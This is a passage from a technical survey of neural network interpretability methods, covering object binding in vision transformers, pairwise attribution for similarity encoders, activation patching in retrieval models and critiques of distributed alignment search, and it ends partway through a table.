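A ViT may also need to match at a smaller scale, by working out which image patches belong to the same object. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (Li, Salehi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a ViT's activations contain this information. This relation differs from the one in the discrimination task, since patches from two identical cars look the same but belong to different objects.

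Li and colleagues trained a probe to score the activations x and y of two image patches with

score(x, y) = xᵀWy + b

where W is a symmetric matrix. At layer 18 of DINOv2-Large, the probe was right for 90.2 per cent of pairs in a set of annotated photographs. Always answering "different" would have scored 72.6 per cent, and a threshold on the distance between the activations scored 77.2 per cent. The best results for ViTs with ImageNet and CLIP pretraining were 84.2 and 82.9 per cent. MAE reached only 76.3 per cent.

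A linear probe did much worse, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that the ViT represents the relation in quadratic form. But a linear probe would have failed even if every image patch had carried a perfect label for its object. The quadratic probe can succeed in that case because it multiplies the two activations and so does the comparison itself. Its accuracy shows that image patches from one object carry compatible codes, which is evidence of attribute features. It is not evidence of a verdict feature, because the ViT may not have compared those codes and stored the result.

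To examine the codes, Li and colleagues used an image of four identical red cars, each divided into patches in the same way. They subtracted the activations of one car from those at the corresponding places on the other three, which should largely cancel the cars' appearance. In the first three principal components, the differences formed three clusters, one for each of those three cars. They conclude that the information distinguishing the cars lies in a low-dimensional subspace.

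That conclusion is less secure for two reasons. First, the averages of any three clusters lie in a plane, so finding three clusters in a few dimensions is weak evidence of how many dimensions a scene with 20 objects would need. Second, the clusters could reflect position, because the cars stood in different places and every image patch of one car was the same distance from its counterpart on another. Li and colleagues show that a transformer can distinguish identical image patches only by their positions, and they suggest that the ViT uses position to tell similar objects apart. Moving the cars between images would help to separate a code for the object from a code for its position.

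They then tested whether the information matters by taking the part of the layer 18 activations that the probe reads and shuffling it among the image patches. For two segmentation tasks, they measured the average overlap between predicted and true regions. Shuffling reduced the overlap from 44.1 to 39.2 per cent when the task was to label regions by category, and from 35.1 to 28.2 per cent when it was to outline individual objects. Averaging this part of the activations across each object's patches, instead of shuffling it, raised the overlap for outlining objects to 37.0 per cent, but this used the objects' true outlines and so supplied part of the answer.

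Li and colleagues retrained the final segmentation layers after each change, so the scores measure what a newly trained layer can extract from the altered activations, not what the original ViT used. The pretraining loss is more informative about the original ViT because they measured it with that network. Shuffling raised the loss from 0.618 to 0.675, about 9 per cent, so the later layers evidently depend on something in the shuffled subspace. But that subspace may also contain information unrelated to object membership, and shuffling a random subspace of the same size might do comparable damage.

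Attention weights only slightly support the idea that the ViT uses the codes to group image patches. In the middle layers, the probe's scores correlated with the next layer's attention weights at 0.16 and 0.20, accounting for at most 4 per cent of the variation. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established a causal link between this grouping and performance on later tasks. A stronger test would replace the code of an image patch on one car with the code of another car and check whether attention within the original network changes accordingly.

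## Explaining the similarity score of a paired encoder

The two inputs to a paired encoder meet only in the final dot product or cosine, so an investigator does not have to locate the comparison first, as they would in most networks. Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024) point out in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* that this separation lets a search system compute and store its document vectors in advance. The investigator still has to find which features of the two inputs produce the numbers that the final step multiplies.

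The separation also makes interventions easier to predict. The score is f(a, b) = g(a)·h(b), where g and h are the two encoders, which are the same network in a Siamese model. An intervention inside one encoder cannot affect the other encoder's vector, so changing g(a) by Δ changes the score by exactly Δ·h(b). A patch to a document's activations therefore changes the score only to the extent that it moves the document's vector along the query's vector.

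### Why single features are not enough

Attribution methods divide an output among the features of the input. Integrated gradients, a common one, moves in small steps from an uninformative reference input, such as a black image, to the actual input. It averages the gradient of the output along the way and multiplies each feature's average gradient by the change in that feature.

Suppose that each input has two features, "red" and "square", all equal to 1, and compare two models:

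f₁ = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂

f₂ = a₁b₂ + a₂b₁

The first model matches red with red and square with square, while the second matches red in one input with square in the other, and both give a score of 2. If all four features rise together from 0 to 1, the gradient for a₁ is b₁ in the first model and b₂ in the second. Both gradients average ½, so a₁ receives ½ in both models, as does every other feature. Holding b fixed and attributing the score to a alone doesn't distinguish the two models either, because a₁ and a₂ then receive 1 each in both.

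*Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) describes integrated gradients as not applicable to paired encoders. An investigator can still compute them, but they do not show which features of one input the model matches with which features of the other.

### Dividing the score among pairs of features

Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, extended integrated gradients to pairs of features, and Moeller and colleagues later generalised the method to encoders with different weights, such as the image and text encoders of CLIP. The derivation starts from four scores, where r_a and r_b are the reference inputs:

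f(a, b) − f(a, r_b) − f(r_a, b) + f(r_a, r_b)

Anything in the score that depends on only one input cancels. A linear score would give exactly zero, for the same reason that it cannot detect a match. For a paired encoder, substituting the dot product and collecting terms gives

[g(a) − g(r_a)] · [h(b) − h(r_b)]

Each bracket is the change in one vector as its input moves from the reference to the actual input. To trace that change back to input features, take the straight line x(α) = r_a + α(a − r_a) and integrate the derivatives along it:

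g_k(a) − g_k(r_a) = Σᵢ (J_a)_ki (a − r_a)ᵢ, with (J_a)_ki = ∫₀¹ ∂g_k(x(α))/∂xᵢ dα

The matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input is the encoder's Jacobian, so J_a is an integrated Jacobian. The same steps give J_b for the other encoder. Multiplying the two brackets yields one attribution for every pair of features:

A_ij = (a − r_a)ᵢ (J_aᵀ J_b)_ij (b − r_b)_j

These attributions add up exactly to the four-score expression. With zeros as references, the model f₁ above has A₁₁ = A₂₂ = 1 and zeros elsewhere, while f₂ has A₁₂ = A₂₁ = 1. The method therefore distinguishes the two models.

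In practice, an average over N points on the line replaces the integral. A text encoder represents each token by hundreds of numbers, so Möller and colleagues add up the attributions within each pair of tokens. For CLIP, this gives one number for each pair of a caption token and an image patch.

The attributions add up to the similarity score only if the three terms containing a reference are zero. Möller and colleagues guarantee this by subtracting the reference's vector from every vector. The reference then maps to the zero vector, which has no direction, so they also replace the cosine with a dot product. Both changes alter the model, so they fine-tune it again, and the exact attributions explain this adjusted model rather than the original. Their best adjusted model reached a rank correlation of 85.9 with the similarity ratings in a standard benchmark, slightly below the 87.6 of its unadjusted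 counterpart.

Moeller and colleagues leave the model as it is. They use a black image and a string of padding tokens as references and assume that the three terms are close to zero. An investigator should check this assumption for any pair by computing the three scores, because the explanation omits their sum.

### What the attributions establish

In one example from Möller and colleagues, the model gives two sentences about coffee a score of 0.82. The attributions connect "not" and "good" in one sentence with "bad" in the other, and "coffee" with "coffee". With N = 500, the attributions sum to the score with an error of 0.001. Opitz and colleagues report the same error at N = 50 for another pair, which scores 0.618.

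The number of steps needed depends on the layer. In the model that Möller and colleagues examined most closely, attributions to layer 9 had an average error of 0.005 after 50 steps, but attributions to layer 7 needed 1,000 steps to reach an error of 0.002. For earlier layers, the error had not begun to converge after 2,500 steps. Attributions to late layers take less computation but are harder to interpret, because attention has already mixed information from the other words into each token. The layer 9 activations for "coffee" may contain much of the rest of the sentence.

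A small error shows that the numerical integration worked, but not that the model uses the pairs with the largest attributions, since countless other matrices have the same total. Möller and colleagues found that, over 1,000 sentence pairs, the top 5 per cent of attributions added up to 77 per cent of the score on average, with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points. For many sentence pairs, the strongest attributions therefore add up to far more or far less than the score. The standard deviation fell below 5 points only when at least 78 per cent of all token pairs were included. A heat map with a few bright cells can thus be a poor summary of why the model gave its score.

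Much of this spread is possible because attributions can be negative, and 38 per cent were negative at layer 11. In one example from Möller and colleagues, attributions to layer 7 or 11 show the word "poorly" lowering the score, but attributions to the encoder's output, 95 per cent of which are positive, do not. The choice of layer can therefore determine whether the explanation shows a mismatch.

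Opitz and colleagues cite a 2024 test in which most retrieval models did no better than chance at ranking documents that differed only in a negation, so the coffee example may not mean that such models understand negation. They conclude that no attribution method is guaranteed to be faithful to the model, and recommend treating each as one piece of evidence.

The four-score formula itself suggests a direct test. To check the attribution for "good" and "bad", an investigator could replace the activations of "good" with the reference's in one encoder, those of "bad" in the other, and then both. If a′ and b′ are the altered versions, the interaction between the two words is

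f(a, b) − f(a′, b) − f(a, b′) + f(a′, b′)

This need not equal A_ij, because the encoders are non-linear and the rest of each sentence stays in place. But if strongly attributed pairs did not have larger interactions than weakly attributed ones, the attributions would be a poor guide to what drives the score.

### Passing relevance back through the layers

BiLRP produces a similar matrix with a different method. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides a network's output among the neurons of the layer below, then among those of the next layer down, and so on to the input. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020) introduced BiLRP to explain similarity scores by propagating relevance from pairs of neurons to pairs in the layer below.

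Suppose that one coordinate of both final vectors is 0.8, so that it contributes 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 to the dot product. In the first input, the coordinate is the sum of 0.6 from neuron p and 0.2 from neuron q. In the second, it is the sum of 0.5 from p and 0.3 from q. The simplest LRP rule divides relevance in proportion to these contributions, which gives:

| First input | Second input: p | Second input: q |
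|---|---|---|
| p | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| q | 0.10 | 0.06 |

The four cells add up to 0.64. Each cell is the product of one number from each input, so the computer doesn't need to track pairs through the network. *Insightful analysis of historical sources at scales beyond human capabilities* (2023) describes a shortcut that runs ordinary LRP once for each coordinate of the final vector and combines the results with a matrix product. *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (2024) adapts the LRP rules to transformers, whose attention layers need special treatment.

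For vectors with 768 coordinates, BiLRP takes 1,536 backward passes, 768 for each input. Integrated Jacobians repeat these passes at each of the N points along the line, but they avoid hand-chosen propagation rules, and the error of the exact version can be measured. BiLRP uses the network's unaltered activations, so a BiLRP map, like a matrix of integrated Jacobians, is a hypothesis to test with an intervention.

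### Removing a feature changes the length of the vector

Intervening on the final vectors seems simple, because the investigator can delete a coordinate and compute the score again. The cosine complicates this. Take

a = (0.8, 0.6, 0) and b = (0.8, 0, 0.6)

Both vectors have length 1, so their dot product and cosine are both 0.64. In face verification, coordinate 1 might represent a facial structure that two photographs share, coordinate 2 the glasses in the first photograph, and coordinate 3 the beard in the second.

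| Coordinates removed from both vectors | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.64 | 1.00 |

Coordinate 1 supplies the whole dot product, so removing it reduces the dot product to 0. Coordinate 2, which represents the glasses, contributes 0.6 × 0 = 0, so removing it leaves the dot product at 0.64. But removing it also shortens a from 1 to 0.8, which raises the cosine from 0.64 to 0.64/0.8 = 0.80. If the system accepts two photographs as the same person above a threshold of 0.7, removing the glasses changes the result from "different" to "same".

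The derivative of the cosine has a term for each effect:

∂cos/∂aᵢ = (1/|a|) (bᵢ/|b| − cos · aᵢ/|a|)

The first term in the brackets comes from the product and the second from normalisation. For coordinate 2 the derivative is 0 − 0.64 × 0.6 = −0.384, so strengthening the glasses feature lowers the score. When the cosine is positive, strengthening any feature that only one input has lowers the score in this way.

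Whether this matters depends on the task. If a is a search query, removing coordinate 2 multiplies the cosine of every document that lacks this feature by 1.25, so the order of those documents doesn't change. If a is a document, only its score rises, and it may move up the ranking. An investigator should therefore report the dot product and the cosine after each edit, along with the ranking or verdict if the system produces one.

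The same kind of edit can show which dimension an odd-one-out choice depends on. In this task, a model finds the most similar pair among three items and leaves out the other item. With a third item c = (0, 0.8, 0.6), the dot products are 0.64 for a and b, 0.48 for a and c, and 0.36 for b and c, so the odd one out is c. Deleting coordinate 1 from all three items reduces the dot product of a and b to zero, and b becomes the odd one out. Deleting coordinate 2 instead leaves the choice at c. Only coordinate 1 is necessary for the original choice, although coordinate 2 supplies the whole dot product of a and c.

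### Masking parts of the input

An investigator without access to the activations can still hide parts of the input. In *Why do These Match?*, Plummer, Vasileva and colleagues (2019) mask regions of an image, measure how much the similarity score falls and build a map of the regions that matter. A second model then picks an attribute, such as "golden", to accompany the map, since a user who sees a whole necklace highlighted cannot tell that it matches a ring because of its colour.

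Plummer and colleagues point out that masking a feature in one image and masking it in both can seem to give conflicting evidence about whether the feature matters. Suppose that two garments count as similar if both have a special button or neither does. When both have the button, masking it in one image lowers the score, but masking it in both leaves the score high.

The four-score formula resolves the conflict. If the score is 1 when both images show the button or both lack it, and 0 otherwise, the formula gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2, a strong interaction. The single and double masks belong to one experiment and should be scored together. The drawback is the number of runs, since Plummer and colleagues note that N masks for one image and M for the other need N × M comparisons. In a paired encoder, however, the computationally intensive encoding needs only N + M runs, because the investigator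 can reuse the stored vectors.

Masking intervenes on the input, so it tests which regions matter but not which internal features do. Covering the button removes its shape, colour and position all at once, and the mask may itself look like an object.

Zheng, Karanam and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Visually Explaining Similarity Models*, make maps from gradients, without masking. Their applications include recognising the same person in different images. For two images of the same class with vectors u and v, they give each coordinate the weight 1 − |uₖ − vₖ|, so that coordinates on which the images agree count most, and use gradients to find the regions that affect the weighted sum. They normalise the vectors to length 1, which may weaken the method. A typical coordinate in a 512-coordinate vector is then about 0.04 in size, so nearly all the weights are close to 1 for any two images. The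 map could therefore mostly show which regions affect the vector in general. Patching the highlighted activations from another image and measuring the change in similarity would test this.

### Patching a search model

In *Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models*, Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff (2024) went further and changed the activations of TAS-B, a paired encoder with 6 layers of 12 attention heads that scores documents by dot product. They investigated how TAS-B tracks how often a document uses a query word, since more frequent use should raise the score if all else is equal.

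For the query "average snowfall nyc", the source is a document about snowfall in New York with an extra "snowfall" at the end. The base is the same document with the filler word "a" in that place, so that both have the same length. From about 6,800 queries, Chen and colleagues chose the 100 for which the extra word changed the scores most, with 100 documents each. They patched activations from the source into the base and computed

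impact = (patched score − base score) / (source score − base score)

An impact of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it reproduced the full effect of the extra word. Four heads stood out: head 9 in layer 0, head 6 in layer 1, head 3 in layer 2 and head 8 in layer 3. Patching them recovered more than the whole increase, and ablating them lowered performance considerably. The four heads had a strong effect on the highest-ranked 10 per cent of documents and almost none on the lowest-ranked.

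The document's encoder never receives the query, so these heads cannot be comparing the two. In two of the heads, the added word attends mainly to its other occurrences in the document. These two heads seem to detect repetition and strengthen the repeated word in the document's vector, which raises the score if the query's vector points the same way.

Two reproductions qualified the result. *Interpreting Multilingual and Document-Length Sensitive Relevance Computations in Neural Retrieval Models* (Savolainen, Amjad and Petcu, 2025) found the same four heads when the extra word came at the end. When it came at the beginning, the effects of all heads were closer to zero, and three of the original four had the lowest effects. *Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers* (van Marken and Petcu, 2025) found that the original code had put the filler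 in the wrong place. With the filler moved, only three of the four heads remained important, and their effect was negative when the extra word came at the beginning. The sign of the heads' effect therefore depends on where the word stands, so they are not a general counter of query words.

The original study also ran a reverse version, in which a filler replaced every occurrence of the query word, and found no important heads. Chen and colleagues suggested that the heads only amplify an existing sign of relevance. Van Marken and Petcu questioned this result because they found that only about 10 per cent of the documents contained the query word, so in most pairs the base and source were identical and the denominator of the impact was zero or nearly zero.

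Van Marken and Petcu then appended the query word to each document repeatedly. Adding another copy failed to raise the score in about 8 per cent of pairs when the document already had one appended copy, and in 39 per cent when it had ten. They left these pairs out of the patching analysis, so their account of how the model handles repetition covers only cases where another copy raised the score, as expected. Documents that end in ten copies of one word are also unlike anything in the model's training data.

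### A head that carries more than one feature

Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models*, used patching to study gender as an unwanted feature. They used 118 queries for which gender should be irrelevant, each with a relevant and a non-relevant document in male, female and neutral wording. In five paired encoders, including TAS-B, patching the gendered words already had an effect before the first layer, so the difference begins in the word embeddings.

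They used path patching to find out how it reaches the final vector. This method transfers a component's effect along one chosen route and leaves the other routes unchanged. In the two models they report in detail, the strongest effects came from two heads in the last layer, and weaker effects came from three heads in the layer before. Replacing the heads' outputs with averages reduced the score differences.

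The ablation did not help with the largest gaps between gendered and neutral documents, where the neutral word also appeared in the query, as in "when is a partner too tall?". Replacing "partner" with a male or female word removes a word that the document shares with the query, so the score can fall for reasons unrelated to gender. The result therefore reflects a flaw in the input pairs as well as a finding about the heads. Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff conclude that the heads carry both gender and term-matching signals. However, the heads cannot literally match terms, because they do not have access to the query. They may carry the document's central words, which in a relevant document are often also in the query.

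Steering by adding a male–female direction to the late heads' outputs shifted the scores towards one gender or the other, depending on the sign. Adding the direction to the word embeddings shrank the score differences towards zero with either sign. An edit that has the same effect with either sign could simply be adding noise, as the paper acknowledges, so only the late-layer result is good evidence that the direction controls gender. Even there, the edit may shift other signals in the same heads, and the steering test covered only 100 documents.

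### Models that read both texts together

Unlike a paired encoder, a cross-encoder reads the query and the document as one text, so its attention heads can compare them directly. *MechIR* (2025), which presents a software toolkit for patching experiments, describes scoring patches by the dot product for paired encoders and usually by logits for cross-encoders.

*Pathway to Relevance* (2025) used path patching on a 12-layer cross-encoder. It reports that "matching heads" detect words in the document related to each query word and send the result to later heads, which add up the matches and give rare words more weight. This resembles BM25, a classic search formula, except that the network also counts words with similar meanings. A paired encoder could not contain such matching heads. If it behaves like BM25, the matching must happen in the dot product.

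Large language models can also judge relevance when prompted. *How do Large Language Models Understand Relevance?* (2025) patches the document, the query, the instruction and the last token separately. It notes that changing a few words rarely makes a relevant document irrelevant, so minimal input pairs are hard to build. The added-word pairs for TAS-B avoid this problem because a graded score can reflect changes too small to flip a yes-or-no answer.

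### Editing sparse features

Sparse autoencoders provide features to edit when the investigator has no hypothesis about particular words. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) changed single features in the query vectors of a search engine for scientific papers. Another language model then compared the top ten results before and after and tried to pick the changed features from five options. When the edited query had a cosine similarity of 0.75 with the original, the language model's accuracy was about 20 per cent higher than when the experimenters rewrote the query in words instead.

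This shows that the edits steer the results in a recognisable direction, but not that the same features were responsible for the original results. To show that, an investigator would have to remove a feature that the query already has and check whether the documents that share it fall in the ranking.

Other studies check whether the autoencoder preserves the information needed for search. *Interpret and Control Dense Retrieval with Sparse Latent Features* (2024) trains the autoencoder to preserve both the vectors and the relation between queries and documents, then runs searches with edited vectors. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025) measures retrieval performance with reconstructed vectors. A good reconstruction shows that the features together retain the information, but not that any individual feature's label is accurate. *Tracing Query Expansion Effects through Sparse Autoencoder Features*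 (2026) examines the layers before the final vector. It trains an autoencoder for every layer of a retrieval model, compares a query's features with and without added text, and uses the features for steering.

Sparse features do not reduce the score to a list of shared features. An autoencoder rebuilds each vector as a sum of feature directions wᵢ with strengths zᵢ for one input and z′ᵢ for the other. Apart from terms that involve a constant offset, the dot product is

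Σᵢⱼ zᵢ z′ⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)

A feature in the query and a different feature in the document jointly contribute to the score whenever their directions are not at right angles. Suppose "snow" and "winter" have directions of length 1 with a dot product of 0.5. A query with only "snow" and a document with only "winter", both at strength 1, score 0.5. Deleting "snow" from the query lowers that score even though the document does not have the "snow" feature, so an investigator has to test pairs of features here too.

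## Checking that a result is not produced by the method

An intervention can change a match judgement through a route that the network never uses on real inputs. If patching one object's activations changes the judgement from "different" to "same", the patch may have overwritten the object's colour, or it may have activated units that are inactive for every real image but still push the output towards "same". A search such as DAS is especially prone to this error because it selects for any subspace that changes the judgement as predicted, whether or not the network normally uses that subspace.

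### A dormant direction

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call the result an interpretability illusion and demonstrate it with a network of three hidden units. For an input x, the activations and the output are

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0·h₁ + 2h₂ + h₃ = x

Only h₃ carries x to the output. The unit h₁ varies with x but is disconnected, because its output weight is zero. The unit h₂ has a large output weight but is dormant, because it is zero for every input.

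This becomes a match judgement if a positive output means "same" and a negative one means "different". The base has x = −1 and the source has x = +1, so their activations differ by (2, 0, 2). Patching along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 adds only the component of that difference along v, which is (1, 1, 0).

| What the patch replaces | Patched activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 |
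| h₁ | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| h₂ | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| h₁ and h₂ | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| h₃ | (−1, 0, 1) | +1 |
| Direction v | (0, 1, −1) | +1 |

Patching v gives the same output as patching h₃, although v does not involve h₃. The patch takes the difference in h₁ and writes part of it into h₂, where it affects the output. Replacing h₁ and h₂ completely has no effect, because h₂ is zero for every input and so stays at zero.

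Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in the language model GPT-2 Small. The model has to finish a sentence in which Mary and John go shopping and John then hands some milk to somebody. The right ending is "Mary", the name that has occurred only once, so the model must detect which name occurs twice. The researchers used DAS to learn two directions for the position of the repeated name, one in the MLP activations of layer 8 and one in the residual stream after that layer. The table shows the percentage by which each patch reduced the logit margin between the right and the wrong name. A reduction above 100 per cent means that the wrong name has the higher logit on average, as intended.

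| What the patch replaces | MLP activations | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7 | 140.7 |
| Only the part of it that later components read | 13.5 | 127.5 |
| All the activations | −8 | 123.6 |

The MLP has 3,072 activations but writes 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations are disconnected from its output. Removing the disconnected part of the learned direction eliminates most of its effect, and patching the whole MLP slightly strengthens the original answer. The residual-stream direction keeps most of its effect in both tests. For that direction, the second row keeps the part read by three attention heads that earlier work identified as important for the task.

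Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices. This suggests that such directions come from the geometry of a large layer rather than from anything the layer has learned.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), including several of the researchers behind DAS, disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that the supposed illusions are real facts about how networks represent information, and that the test for them would also reject good directions. Their example is h₃ in the three-unit network. The part of its direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and they calculate that patching along this part keeps only 20 per cent of the effect. In the example above, the output would rise from −1 to −0.6, and the verdict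 would stay "different".

This calculation leaves the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2) at its reduced length, whereas a subspace patch uses vectors of length 1. Wu and colleagues note that the original test rescaled the vector. Rescaling removes the shortfall, although they claim it makes the shortfall larger. The rescaled patch adds (0, 0.8, 0.4), which raises the output by 1.6 + 0.4 = 2, from −1 to +1. But v also passes the rescaled test, because the network has a single output and any patch along its output weights transfers that output completely. The three-unit network therefore can't show whether the test works in a larger model.

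Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. In GPT-2, patching the MLP direction changed the model's choice of name in only 4.2 per cent of cases, compared with 74.8 per cent for the residual-stream direction. They regard 4 per cent as a failure to find anything. They also point out that a patch can roughly halve the logit margin without changing any answer, for example by lowering the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues defend the use of the margin, arguing that several components often share a signal, so patching three that each remove half the margin would reliably change the answer.

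In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues used patches to make a model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". They trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only return the source's answer, and that there is no evidence it would work for other facts.

The remaining dispute is over whether to describe the MLP as playing no part in the task or as containing two subspaces that both carry the name's position but cancel each other out. Makelov and colleagues concede that either description fits the patching results, and that rotating the hidden layer of the three-unit network would make v look like the direction that carries x. They still think cancellation is unlikely, because it would have to be almost exact in many layers and because the effect persists when the weights are random. Wu and colleagues argue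 that a distributed representation isn't illusory just because part of it is disconnected.

The two groups disagree less about practice. Both locate the name's position in the residual stream after layer 8, and both test their GPT-2 directions on new examples. Makelov and colleagues recommend applying DAS to the residual stream because everything earlier layers write at a token must pass through it. Lepori and colleagues followed this advice in their ViTs. The advice offers less protection in a ViT than at GPT-2's last token, because information about an object can also bypass the object's tokens by travelling through background tokens.

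### Any algorithm can fit almost any network

DAS looks for variables in rotated coordinates, so it assumes that the network stores them in linear subspaces. If a network stores colour along a curve, a rotation may miss it. The obvious remedy is to replace the rotation with a more flexible invertible map φ, which gives the patch

h′ = φ⁻¹(m⊙φ(h_source) + (1−m)⊙φ(h_base))

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this remedy goes too far. If φ can be any invertible map, some φ will give a perfect IIA for any algorithm in any network that meets five assumptions:

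1. The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for digital images and texts.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order of layers, to hold the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

These assumptions suggest how such a map can exist. No two inputs share activations, so the activations determine the input, and φ can write the algorithm's variables into separate coordinates, each tagged with the input it came from. After a patch, some tags come from the base and others from the source. No single input produces that mixture, so φ⁻¹ can map it to any activations that lead to the answer the algorithm predicts, and the third assumption guarantees that some exist. The inputs are countable, so the map can assign activations to the possible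 mixtures one by one.

Such a map is a lookup table, so it could make a network seem to compare two colours when the map itself contains the result of every comparison. Sutter and colleagues describe it as extreme overfitting, and their theorem does not guarantee that anyone could learn it from limited data.

Their experiments show that gradient descent can nevertheless learn powerful maps. They used reversible neural networks as φ and returned to the equality task (w = x) = (y = z). With a rotation as φ, the IIA for the two-equality algorithm fell sharply in the third layer of a trained network, as in the original DAS experiments. With a reversible network, it was close to perfect in every layer, so it no longer gave evidence of where the network computes the equalities.

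In untrained networks with random weights, the most complex map reached an IIA of over 80 per cent for the same algorithm, where guessing would give about 50 per cent. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because an untrained network fails the fifth assumption. The high score must come largely from the map, since the network cannot do the task.

Sutter and colleagues found a starker result in language models. They tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on choosing between two names. The non-linear map reached 100 per cent IIA in untrained models of every size, although only the two largest sizes ever learned the task. For the largest model, an eight-layer map had almost perfect IIA throughout training, whereas a rotation came close only towards the end, roughly as the model's accuracy rose.

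Even a rotation sometimes gave an IIA higher than the model's accuracy. Sutter and colleagues have the intuition that rotations are safe, but say they cannot justify it formally. They advise using linear maps if there is independent reason to think that the features are linear. Otherwise the investigator has to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, a problem that researchers never resolved for probes.

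Testing the map on new inputs is a more practical constraint. When the training and test sets contained different names, the learned map had low IIA on the test set. A map that captures how the network represents position should still work on new names, whereas one that stores answers for particular names would not.

### Activations that no input produces

A patch combines parts of two runs, and the combination may be unlike anything the network computes on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose the natural activations for one class fill a disc of radius r around the origin. Patching the first coordinate of a source at (r, 0) into a base at (0, r) gives (r, r), which is √2·r from the centre and therefore outside the disc. With enough pairs, some patched activations will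 fall outside the natural region unless it is a box with sides parallel to the axes.

Grant and colleagues measured how far three methods shift activations in language models away from natural ones: patching along a difference of means, reconstructing activations with an SAE, and Boundless DAS. With all three, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other. The methods can still be valid, because the difference may lie in directions that don't affect later layers. The difference matters if it activates a part of the network that natural inputs leave inactive.

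Their worked example has three ReLU units, which receive four activations:

u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

A positive total means "same" and a total of zero means "different". Each verdict has two natural activation patterns. The mean of the "same" patterns minus the mean of the "different" patterns is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and the patch adds this vector to a "different" pattern.

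| Activations | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Same": (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| "Same": (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| "Different": (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Different": (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The patch flips both verdicts, so its flip rate would be 100%. But one of the flips depends entirely on u₃, which is inactive for all four natural patterns. If we move the patched activations to the nearest mixture of natural "same" patterns, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the total falls to zero and both flips disappear.

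A patch can also have side effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third answer and a context signal. Normally the signal must exceed 1 to produce the third answer, but after the patch 0.75 is enough. An investigator who tested only weak signals would miss this change. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how far patched activations depart from natural ones and repeating the intervention in different contexts.

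Synthetic images make it easy to compare patched activations with natural ones. Patching a blue circle's colour into a red square should give activations close to those of a real blue square, and the investigator can run the network on a blue square to check. Grant and colleagues build a similar comparison into DAS. They average the natural activations that have the expected values of the variables, then penalise patched activations for their distance from that average.

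On a synthetic problem with ten classes, training with this penalty alone, instead of the usual DAS loss, reduced the distance between the natural and patched distributions from 0.032 to 0.007, while the IIA stayed above 99 per cent. Subspaces learned this way also transferred better to classes they were not trained on. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, adding a small penalty to Boundless DAS reduced the distance without lowering the IIA. Grant and colleagues caution that a smaller distance lowers the risk of activating a hidden pathway but does not eliminate it.

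The penalty might also constrain the non-linear maps of Sutter and colleagues. In an untrained network, natural activations with the right variable values do not produce the right answers, so a map could not easily keep the penalty low while matching the algorithm. This remains a conjecture because Grant and colleagues tested only linear maps.

Some experiments use unnatural activations on purpose. Lepori and colleagues, for example, inserted made-up colours, unlike those of any real object, into ViTs. Such a patch tests what the network can compare, but it is weaker evidence about how the network compares real objects.

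### The wrong-source control, worked through

A control repeats an experiment with one essential part changed, so that the effect should disappear or change in a known way. In the ViTs, Lepori and colleagues ran a control that took the colour from the wrong object in the source image, and it never did better than chance. This result rules out a rival explanation only if that explanation predicts that the control would beat chance.

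To test a change from mismatch to match, we can use a base with a red square and a blue square, and a source with a blue circle (the right object) and a green triangle (the wrong one). For the opposite change, we can use a base with two blue squares and a source with a red circle and a green triangle. In this case, either source colour creates a mismatch. The table gives the percentage of patches that produce the verdict predicted for the right object's colour.

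| What the patch does | Right object, "different" to "same" | Right object, "same" to "different" | Wrong object, "different" to "same" | Wrong object, "same" to "different" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfers the patched object's colour | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
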